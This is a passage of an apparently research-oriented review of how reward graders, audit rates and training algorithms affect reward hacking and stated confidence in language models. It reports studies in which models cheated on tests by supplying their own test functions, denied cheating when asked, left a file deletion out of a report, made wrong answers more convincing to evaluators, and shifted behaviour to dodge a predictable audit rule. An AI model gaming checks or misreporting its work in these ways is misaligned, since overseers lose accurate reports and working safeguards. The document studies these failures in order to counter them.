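The grader must also keep confidence from affecting the score of answers she doesn't audit. A reward model that gives higher scores to a confident tone doesn't give these answers a constant reward, even if its instructions say to ignore tone. A developer could remove statements of confidence before the reward model scores the answer, though tone is harder to remove than a stated percentage.

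Adjusting the audit rate to the report can save further checks. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies students who earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants each perceive the quality correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. With a single audit rate, the assistant must mark half the assignments to make effort worthwhile, because a lazy student can claim the common grade and usually be right. Guessing the common grade earns less if each report of it has a 10% chance of being checked and each report of the rare grade has a 29% chance. With three students grading each assignment, the assistant's workload then falls to 18% of assignments.

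Because the reward in this model has a fixed size, more checking can't make up for accuracy that is too low. If students and assistants perceived the quality correctly only 65% of the time, no rate of checking would make honest effort the dominant strategy.

### Rare penalties in reinforcement learning

The audit inequality depends on the average loss *D*, so a 1% chance of losing 200 points counts the same as a certain loss of 2. A training algorithm must estimate that average from a limited number of samples. The next table keeps *D* at 2, so "unsure" is better than "sure" by 0.7 points on hard questions.

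| Audit rate | Penalty *L* | Standard deviation of the score for "sure" | Chance that 16 "sure" reports bring no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.0 | almost zero |
| 10% | 19.1 | 4.7 | 37% |
| 1% | 199.1 | 15.4 | 91% |

To reduce the noise in the average score to half of that 0.7-point difference, training needs about 8 "sure" reports if every report is audited, 180 if 10% are audited and 1,900 if 1% are audited. Until a penalty occurs, "sure" looks like the better report in every sample.

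Developers sometimes clip rewards so that extreme values don't destabilise training, which can make the applied penalty smaller than the stated one. If the code raises every reward below −5 to −5, *D* falls from 2 to 0.59 at a 10% audit rate and to 0.06 at a 1% rate. Both are below 0.83, so inflated reports again earn more reward than honest ones. To prevent this, the grader would have to audit at least 14% of "sure" answers.

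A less obvious problem is that normalising rewards can cap the effect of a penalty, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Many versions then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. With this division, one heavily penalised response in a group of 16 gets a normalised score of at worst −3.75, and each of the other 15 gets close to +0.25. Those 15 can include equally bad responses that the grader didn't audit.

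In the running example, this cap can reverse the incentive. Suppose a group contains eight "sure" and eight "unsure" responses to a hard question, and each answer is independently right with probability 0.4. If the grader catches no errors, the eight "sure" responses have a combined normalised score of +7.7. If she catches one, their score never falls below −2.0, however large the penalty. At a 10% audit rate, she catches no errors in 61% of such groups, so training pushes the policy toward "sure" on average at any value of *L*. She would have to audit more than about 26% of "sure" answers for training to favour "unsure" on average.

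Without the division, the audit inequality applies again. Li and colleagues prove that the average update from a given batch then depends only on each cheating response's chance of being audited and on how much its reward changes if the audit catches it. Dropping the division therefore corrects the direction of training, but the noise remains, so rare penalties are still inefficient.

### Training on partly audited rewards

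Several experiments in 2026 trained language models on rewards that a stronger check corrected only some of the time. The audits covered cheating or general answer quality rather than stated confidence, so the experiments test how auditing works more directly than they test honest reporting.

Li and colleagues started with models that already cheated in about a quarter of their responses. In a programming environment, a model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader then ran. The reward was 3.5 for passing the tests, 0.5 for an ordinary failure, and −2.5 for a cheat that the audit caught. They could audit about a third of passing responses.

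Random audits of single responses left the cheating rate at 46% to 56% late in training. A version of the audit inequality explains this, because a cheating response still scored 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52 on average, three times the reward for an honest failure. To deter cheating, random audits would have had to cut a caught response's score to about −5.6 or lower, even before allowing for normalisation.

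Another method used the same penalty and budget rule but audited whole groups of responses to the same prompt, starting with the groups in which the fewest responses passed. It reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. GRPO most strongly reinforces a cheat that passes while most of its group fails, so catching those cheats helps most to reduce cheating. The method also needed about half as many checks as random audits, because fewer responses passed once cheating declined.

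In a second environment, with arithmetic puzzles, noisy updates reduced accuracy. One correction scaled up the effect of each audit so that the average update matched that of auditing everything. It suppressed cheating, but its accuracy on new problems ended 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points below that of the low-pass method, while auditing everything ended within about two points of it. Matching the average update therefore wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Part of the loss came from which groups the correction audited, since choosing them by the number of passes recovered most of the loss in one run.

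*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more favourable result for random audits in a much smaller setting. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits, and the ordinary verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but wrong digits before them, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell. With a correction based on audits, correctness rose and copying fell at all three audit rates tested, the lowest being 25%.

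*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent mild penalties with rare severe ones, holding the product of audit rate and penalty size constant. Small models were trained against a reward model, and two larger reward models served as the audit. The penalty increased with the gap between the ordinary reward and the audited reward, once the ordinary reward was higher by more than a set tolerance. Rare audits with severe penalties did barely better than no audits. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the trained model's win rate, as judged by other language models, by about 4 percentage points.

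This fits the argument about noise, but the comparison doesn't isolate frequency and severity, because some of the improvement may have come from correcting more rewards. Each audit replaced the ordinary reward with the audited one before applying the fine, so auditing ten times as often corrected ten times as many rewards. In the running example, the same effect raises *D* from 2.02 to 2.18 if the grader keeps *aL* at 2 and raises *a* from 2% to 20%.

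Wang and colleagues also tested a targeted rule, which audited a response whenever its ordinary reward exceeded a second reward model's score by a fixed amount. Each targeted audit was only about as useful as a random one. Slightly more training responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which Wang and colleagues call a first sign that policies learn to avoid a predictable audit rule.

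Li and colleagues' rule has no fixed threshold, but a policy could still shift its cheating to groups where many responses pass, because the grader audits those last. Cheating did spread beyond groups with few passing responses when a caught cheat earned only the ordinary failure score of 0.5. GRPO limits the gain from this shift, because a passing response gets less reinforcement as more of its group passes, and none if every response earns the same reward.

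## Whether trained models overclaim where graders cannot check

The theory predicts that a policy will drift towards "sure" wherever the grader can't check its answers. Many trained models do sound too sure, but this doesn't confirm the prediction, because other causes would produce much the same behaviour. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining produces false statements even from true text. A model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. It may also imitate encyclopedias and textbooks, which rarely hedge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists grading as one of four sources of hallucination. The others are limits on what any computable model can get right, faults in the training data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

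Showing that grading causes overclaiming requires comparisons. If it does, a model should overclaim more after training with a grader who can't check its claims than it did before, and more than it would after the same training with a grader who can check them.

### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers and the evaluators had little time to find them. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on tests they wrote.

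For the reading task, the researchers trained one version against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had each written only two or three simple tests.

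| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so it doesn't come from less effort either. One of those programs passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

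Both versions of each model share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the increase. But the study measured what evaluators believed, and a program contains no statement of confidence. The study is evidence that RLHF can make errors more convincing, which is related to overclaiming but not the same.

Wen and colleagues also retrained the models with a reward for true correctness. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved increased much less. In the reading task, the new reward changed two things: it checked the answer, and it ignored the argument, so the model was no longer rewarded for being persuasive. The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards were based on tests of the program and differed only in which tests were used, either the two easiest or the full set, which averaged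 34 tests. Of these studies, it comes closest to an experiment on the grader's ability to check, although the human evaluation covered only 160 questions and a single programming model.

### What reward models pay for confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated when in training models start to sound confident. They asked models to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, as did a GPT-3 version fine-tuned on example answers. The RLHF versions expressed certainty more often. Imitation of confident prose is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the models trained only to predict text hedged more. For Llama 2, however, the comparison does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of RLHF.

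The researchers then used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. It scored plain statements highest, at an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with an expression of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. In a separate test, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. A plain statement therefore works much like "sure" in the running example, and a model can overstate its confidence by leaving out its doubts.

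The human ratings behind the reward model show a much smaller difference. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a bias against uncertainty, but a rater who checked every answer could produce the same difference if hedged answers are wrong more often. In the running example, a fair rater would reject far more of the honest policy's "unsure" answers than of its "sure" ones.

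Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed this ambiguity by changing only the confidence score attached to each response. They added a random score out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to responses with high scores, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response.

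They then trained models with PPO. In one version, some training prompts asked for a confidence score and an ordinary reward model graded the replies. Another version used the same prompts, but its reward model had extra training to prefer high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3 8B answering without written reasoning. The last column adds accuracy to calibration error, which gives the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

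| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51.5% | 42.6 points | 94.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF, no confidence prompts | 54.1% | 41.1 points | 95.2 |
| Confidence prompts, ordinary reward model | 53.8% | 45.9 points | 99.7 |
| Confidence prompts, corrected reward model | 54.4% | 37.5 points | 91.9 |

A sum of 99.7 means that the third version probably claimed complete certainty on almost every question, which is very close to a policy of always reporting certainty. Its confidence also did little or no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The last two versions differ only in the reward model, so the comparison is strong evidence that grades can change stated confidence.

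But the model was already badly overconfident before RLHF, so this reward model can't have caused that. Ordinary RLHF without confidence prompts didn't clearly worsen calibration. Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration, yet Llama's calibration error fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons, partly because its accuracy rose. Their description fits Mistral 7B better, since its error rose on five of the six question sets when it answered directly.

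The corrected reward model had no access to the truth. It learned to reward confidence on the kind of response people prefer, so the experiment mostly changed what the grader rewarded without changing its ability to check responses.

### Graders who have the right answer

If people penalise hedges because they can't check the answer, the penalty should disappear once they can. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by giving judges a reference answer and adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to responses without changing their content. Human judges marked 87.3% of plain responses correctly and 87.0% of hedged ones, so the hedges made almost no difference. The test used only nine people and 100 responses, but the result fits the view that people penalise hedges because they can't check the answer.

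Language models given the same reference answers did worse. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers written by GPT-4, but only 73.7% after the researchers hedged them. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Llama 3 70B's fell by only 3 points, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones.

GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, 11.4% compared with 17.9%. If an answer is right with probability *p*, adding a hedge therefore reduces its chance of acceptance by

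0.190*p* + 0.065(1 − *p*)

This is positive for every *p*, so a policy trained against this judge would do best by never hedging, even on answers that are almost certainly wrong. The judge's answer key doesn't prevent this, because the judge marks down doubt either way.

These judges are old by late-2026 standards, but newer work finds the same bias in reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. After a correction that greatly reduced the bias, the models scored unhedged answers higher on questions where they had originally ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them wrongly.

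That is a clear improvement, but the preference now depends on which facts the reward model has learned, and the policy may have learned different ones. A policy that is right about an obscure fact could get a higher reward by hedging, because the reward model hasn't learned that fact. It could also get a higher reward by confidently stating an easy fact that it guessed correctly.

Correcting other biases may also affect hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on long answers removes the words that express doubt, which could make a policy rely more on sounding confident. The paper doesn't test this prediction directly.

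### Signals inside the model

Grading incentives matter less if a model can't distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this distinction in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each began its reply. They took the model's highest score for any token (a word or piece of a word) that would begin an ordinary answer, and subtracted its highest score for any token that would begin an admission such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering.

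When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers traced this decision to a small part of each network, a median of 5.2% of its components. Components that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, and the ones that push it towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the effect. The researchers also trained a small separate network to read these components and predict whether the model should answer. Its output was correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than using the margin alone.

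This makes a complete lack of self-knowledge an unlikely explanation, at least for unanswerable questions. But the small network learned from labelled examples, and the original model may have no easy way to use the same information. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues gives little support to the incentive explanation over imitation. Training that rewards guessing could strengthen the components that push a model to answer, but so could pretraining on text in which most questions get an answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite the argument that grading rewards guessing, but they studied only finished models. A test would have to compare the same components before and after training, or after training with different graders. The incentive explanation also fits poorly with the finding that the models leaned towards abstaining on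 32% of the questions they could have answered, because a strong general reward for guessing should have made this mistake rare.

In some cases, models do seem to overclaim because they don't recognise that information is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about preferences that the available information didn't determine. The models made hidden assumptions, such as completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Giving them an explicit option to express uncertainty stopped this in some settings, where the models could apparently recognise the gap but didn't mention it by default. In the other settings, rewarding models for admitting doubt would help only if training also taught them to notice the gap.

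Wen and colleagues also found no sign that their model represented its own errors internally. Their probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. This is weak evidence that the misleading programs were honest mistakes, because the probe may have missed a signal that another method would find.

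### Agents' reports on their own work

Agents make checking harder because they may work for hours and then summarise what they did in a few paragraphs, which are often all the user sees.

Suppose an agent's experiment partly fails because a file is missing, but its summary reports a success. The agent may have misread its results, or it may have imitated research papers, which usually present results favourably. Grading could also be the cause, since a grader who sees only the summary can't penalise the agent for omitting a failure they don't know about. Training that rewards short summaries could likewise lead the agent to leave out the failure.

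*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives direct evidence that models deny things they have done. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation here than when a model forgets a date, because an agent can often still read the record of its actions.

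News coverage in December 2026 suggested that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals' models. It drew on a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures compare developers, so they don't show whether either company's models have improved. An earlier test of 13 models, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1, but it used different tasks, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into a trend.

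A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee honest reports. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent clearing space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Training could reduce such deletions without making the agent more likely to report the ones that still happen.

### An experiment that varies only the checking

None of these studies changed only the grader's ability to check and then measured stated confidence. Such an experiment could work as follows:

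1. Take one model and have it answer several thousand questions whose answers the researchers know. Keep these answers fixed.
2. Make identical copies of the model and train each copy only on the confidence it reports for the fixed answers. Accuracy then stays the same in every copy, which it didn't in the PPO experiments.
3. Grade every copy with the same judge, instructions, range of scores and number of training steps. For one copy, the judge's prompt includes the reference answer. For the other, it includes a passage of equal length that doesn't settle the question.
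4. Test both copies on new questions of the same kind, again with answers from the original model, and compare stated confidence with accuracy. Repeat the training several times, because individual runs can differ by chance.

The judge must be unable to answer the questions without the reference. Otherwise, both copies will have a grader who can check their reports. A third copy that gets the same score for every report would show how much confidence changes when the scores give no incentive to change it.

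If the judge's inability to check answers is the main cause of overconfidence, the copy whose judge has the reference should become better calibrated, while the other stays overconfident or gets worse. If the judge marks down doubt even when it has the reference, as GPT-4o did, both copies should become more confident. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it could still learn the correct average confidence from a proper scoring rule and the reference, but it would report that number for every answer. If neither copy changes, habits from earlier training are probably too strong for this amount of grading to change.

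Adding an error penalty as a second factor would help separate the first two views. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training with a penalty whose size the developer chooses, but its grader always has the correct answer. Researchers could let the copies say "I don't know" instead of giving the fixed answer, then run all four combinations of a judge with or without the reference and a reward with or without the penalty. Both views predict that the penalty will encourage abstention when the judge has the reference. Without the reference, the second view predicts that the penalty won't make the policy abstain more often when its answer would be wrong than when it would be right, because the judge can't identify which answers to penalise.

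## Whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over

Developers can train a policy to report its confidence honestly on questions whose answers they know, and hope that it stays honest on questions whose answers they can't check.

If a policy can tell checkable questions from uncheckable ones, game theory alone gives no reason to expect honesty on the first kind to carry over to the second. A strategy can assign a different report to each situation a player can distinguish, so uneven audits could leave a policy honest in mathematics and always "sure" in history. If a credulous grader scores the uncheckable questions, the best strategy is to be honest where someone checks and overstate confidence elsewhere. If nobody grades the uncheckable questions, every report on them is equally good, and the theory makes no prediction.

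Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that even perfect feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. In their example, developers train a weather reporter on questions they can check, about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which they can't check. One agent that passes this training reports its own best estimate, while another reports whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right, the two agents give the same answers, so feedback that depends only on answers can't favour the honest one. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would produce either agent.

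### How a reporting habit can spread

A policy uses many of the same weights for every question, so training on one subject also changes its reports on others. Suppose its log-odds of reporting "unsure" on a hard arithmetic question are the sum of two adjustable numbers, one shared by all subjects and one specific to arithmetic. For a hard history question, they are the sum of the shared number and one specific to history. In both subjects, the policy starts by reporting "unsure" on 1% of hard questions, which is a log-odds of −4.6. If training on checked arithmetic raises the arithmetic share to 99%, or +4.6, each of the two arithmetic numbers rises by 4.6. Because one of them is shared, the log-odds for history rise to 0, and the policy reports "unsure" on half of the hard history questions without any training on history.

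Overconfidence learned on unchecked questions can also carry over to checked ones. Suppose developers train on both subjects at once, with the checking grader from the fourth view for arithmetic and the credulous one for history. "Unsure" scores 0.1 more than "sure" in arithmetic, but "sure" scores 0.5 more than "unsure" in history. The shared number therefore initially moves towards "sure", which makes the arithmetic reports more confident too.

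In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured this kind of spillover by training models to judge whether short programs were correct. A model earned a reward for answering "buggy" only if it gave an input that made the program fail. It earned a smaller reward for answering "correct", which was never checked. When the expected reward for an honest "buggy" was three times the reward for bluffing, two models began calling about half of the correct programs buggy. The reward on those programs favoured the right verdict, so the models must have learned a preference for the word "buggy" from the buggy programs and carried it over to the correct ones.

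Some of their results could reflect either a habit of honesty that outlasts its incentive or an incentive that remained. In a logic task, they first trained a model with a generous reward for honesty, then cut the reward to a level at which the same model, trained at that level from the start, had fallen to between 4% and 15% honest. After the cut, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. But the first phase had raised its success rate at proving its honest verdicts from 0.66 to 0.77. At that rate, an honest attempt still received about 7% more reward than a bluff after the cut, so the incentive alone could explain the result. One run is better evidence of a habit, because it ended 83% honest after a cut that gave bluffing slightly more reward, though further practice may have restored the incentive to be honest there too.

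*Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers more direct support for the idea that honesty is a general habit. Models trained to admit mistakes on a simple set of tasks were also more honest about hidden objectives in quite different settings. But those objectives came from the prompt, and a model may be less able to describe an objective it acquired through training.

### A reward for being right and for knowing it

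The best-known attempt to train honest confidence through reinforcement learning comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it and states a confidence *r*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*r* − *y*)²

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the second is the Brier penalty, which makes an honest confidence report optimal for any given answer. The worry is that the model might improve its calibration by deliberately giving wrong answers, which would work if the Brier penalty were the only term. If the model's best answer has a 0.4 chance of being right, giving it with 0.4 confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24, whereas giving a wrong answer with zero confidence has none.

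Adding the right-or-wrong term removes this temptation. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the report is honest, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

The expected reward rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. The honest attempt now gets 0.16, the same answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets −0.09, and the deliberate error gets 0. Under the right-or-wrong reward alone, the honest and inflated reports would both get 0.4.

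The result depends on the size of the confidence penalty. Let *S*(*r*, *y*) be any proper penalty and let a right answer earn *λ*. Making a better answer always pay requires

*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ *λ* for every *p*

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so *λ* = 1 is enough. If the Brier penalty were doubled without raising *λ*, the condition would fail, and a deliberate error would beat any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. For the logarithmic score, the left side is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite *λ* works for every *p*. With *λ* = 1 and natural logarithms, a deliberate error beats any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

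Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small game. The model saw at most five draws from a set of five symbols and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic version, it almost always gave the invalid answer with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but 0% accurate. When trained with the Brier version, it reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't cause this collapse, though it did slightly worse than the Brier version. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalises the theory by giving conditions under which a pair of rewards for right and wrong answers encourages both accuracy and calibration.

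### Results inside and outside the training subject

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, either on mathematics or on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They then tested the mathematics version on five datasets it hadn't trained on, and the HotpotQA version on six.

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
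|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

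The calibration reward roughly halved the error on unfamiliar datasets, while the right-or-wrong reward increased it. The same HotpotQA training also gave similar results on OLMo-2 and Qwen3. A model trained with the right-or-wrong reward and asked to discuss its uncertainty still had an error of 0.39 outside HotpotQA, so that instruction explains only a small part of the gain.

Some honesty did carry over, but much less than the calibration errors suggest. On the datasets in the third row, a policy that stated 56.2% confidence on every unfamiliar question would have a Brier score of about 0.25, and the trained model scored 0.21. After mathematics training, the model scored 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time, though it would have had to know that average. This suggests that the mathematics-trained model's confidence in other subjects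 was little help in deciding which answers to trust.

A model can also look well calibrated on a single dataset by accident. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave confidence scores of 85–100% almost every time, so it looked well calibrated on a commonsense test where its accuracy was about 90%.

Later work found that accuracy and calibration conflict more in practice than the theorem implies. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that improving calibration often lowers accuracy, and gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards to avoid this. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a version of Llama with each of the earlier rewards. Its accuracy on mathematics was 52.1% with the calibration reward and 59.5% with the right-or-wrong reward.

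This is consistent with the theorem, which compares finished answers and doesn't describe how fast a model improves. Since an honest report earns *p*², raising *p* slightly from 0.1 adds only 0.2 times the increase to the calibration reward, but adds the full increase to the right-or-wrong reward. The calibration reward therefore rewards an honest model less for improving on questions it usually gets wrong. None of these studies tested whether this explains the lost accuracy.

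### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic before answering them. A small added component read the prediction from each network's internal activity. The test questions came from topics the training questions hadn't covered.

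The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. This increase may not show successful transfer, because the models' confidence often correlated more strongly with how consistently they would choose the same option than with their accuracy. For one model trained and tested on medicine, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Accuracy had the stronger correlation when the same model was trained and tested on arithmetic, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency.

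The arithmetic test topics closely resembled the training topics, while the medical ones didn't. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' predictions also switched to following the consistency of their answers. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. Models can apparently predict how consistent their answers are on any question, but have to learn from examples how often their consistent answers are right.

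Yax and colleagues measure consistency as 1 minus the entropy of the answer distribution, scaled so that an even spread scores 0. Four cases with four options show what this measure misses:

| The model's probabilities | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 50% on the right option, 50% on one wrong option | 0.50 | 0.50 |
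| 25% on each option | 0 | 0.25 |

Consistency separates guesses from settled answers, but it doesn't show whether a settled answer is true. A model that has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one will repeat it just as reliably. In the medical test, predictions were much too high on many questions where the model nearly always chose the same wrong option.

Errors that a model repeats when asked again aren't rare. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three samples repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence predicted errors better than agreement among the samples did, so a model may have information about its errors that this agreement doesn't capture, at least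 on familiar kinds of trivia.

A developer could reward agreement among a model's answers on uncheckable questions, since this requires no answer key. But in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems became almost perfectly consistent while its accuracy fell to zero. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, reward a model for marking an answer "sure" when at least five of ten samples agree with it. They also reward correct answers to stop the model from agreeing on a wrong one, so their method still requires an answer key.

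An and Xu's comparisons also show that a model trained to admit uncertainty can become too cautious outside its training data. R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model on examples of when to admit uncertainty, worked well on its training dataset. But on unfamiliar trivia, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly without abstaining fell from 68.4% to 26.3%. With An and Xu's method, the share was 61.7%.

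Whether honesty carries over may also depend on how someone asks for the model's confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training improved confidence reports in new subjects, but the gains transferred less well to new kinds of confidence task. Training on several kinds at once partly solved this.

### Three approaches from autumn 2026

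In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Both used an error penalty that matched a stated confidence threshold. The selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% while making fewer errors. On a second dataset, of real search queries, it made fewer errors than an untrained filter but scored slightly below a system that never answers. Automatic grading had marked some correct answers wrong, and after a partial human review the selector's score on this dataset was close to zero.

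Four ways of training the model itself gave no consistent differences. One difficulty is that the algorithm compares rewards within the group of responses sampled for each question. If every response in the group is an answer, a larger penalty lowers all their rewards equally and doesn't change the comparison.

Lee and Lee also have the model report its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward penalises any gap between this and the model's confidence in the answer, and if the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. This improved calibration in new subjects with little loss of accuracy, but the combined reward is no longer proper. If both added penalties had a weight of 1, the best stated confidence in an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right would be about 0.32. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower stated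 confidence, which helps when a model is overconfident but isn't the same as honesty.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a user who can tolerate few errors needs a model to rank its answers well by confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward is highest on average when a model states the true probability, but models trained on it tended to use a few round numbers, which can't separate the safest answers from the rest. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence cutoff that would keep errors below a chosen rate. It then rewards right answers above the cutoff, wrong answers below it, and variety in the confidence numbers.

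In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the comparison method. For Terven and colleagues, that method is a filter based on the original model's confidence, and for the others it is Damani and colleagues' reward, with Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics.

| Study | Measure | Questions like the training data | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terven and colleagues | Share of given answers that were wrong | 23.0% → 14.5% | 63.6% → 43.0% |
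| Lee and Lee | Calibration error | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
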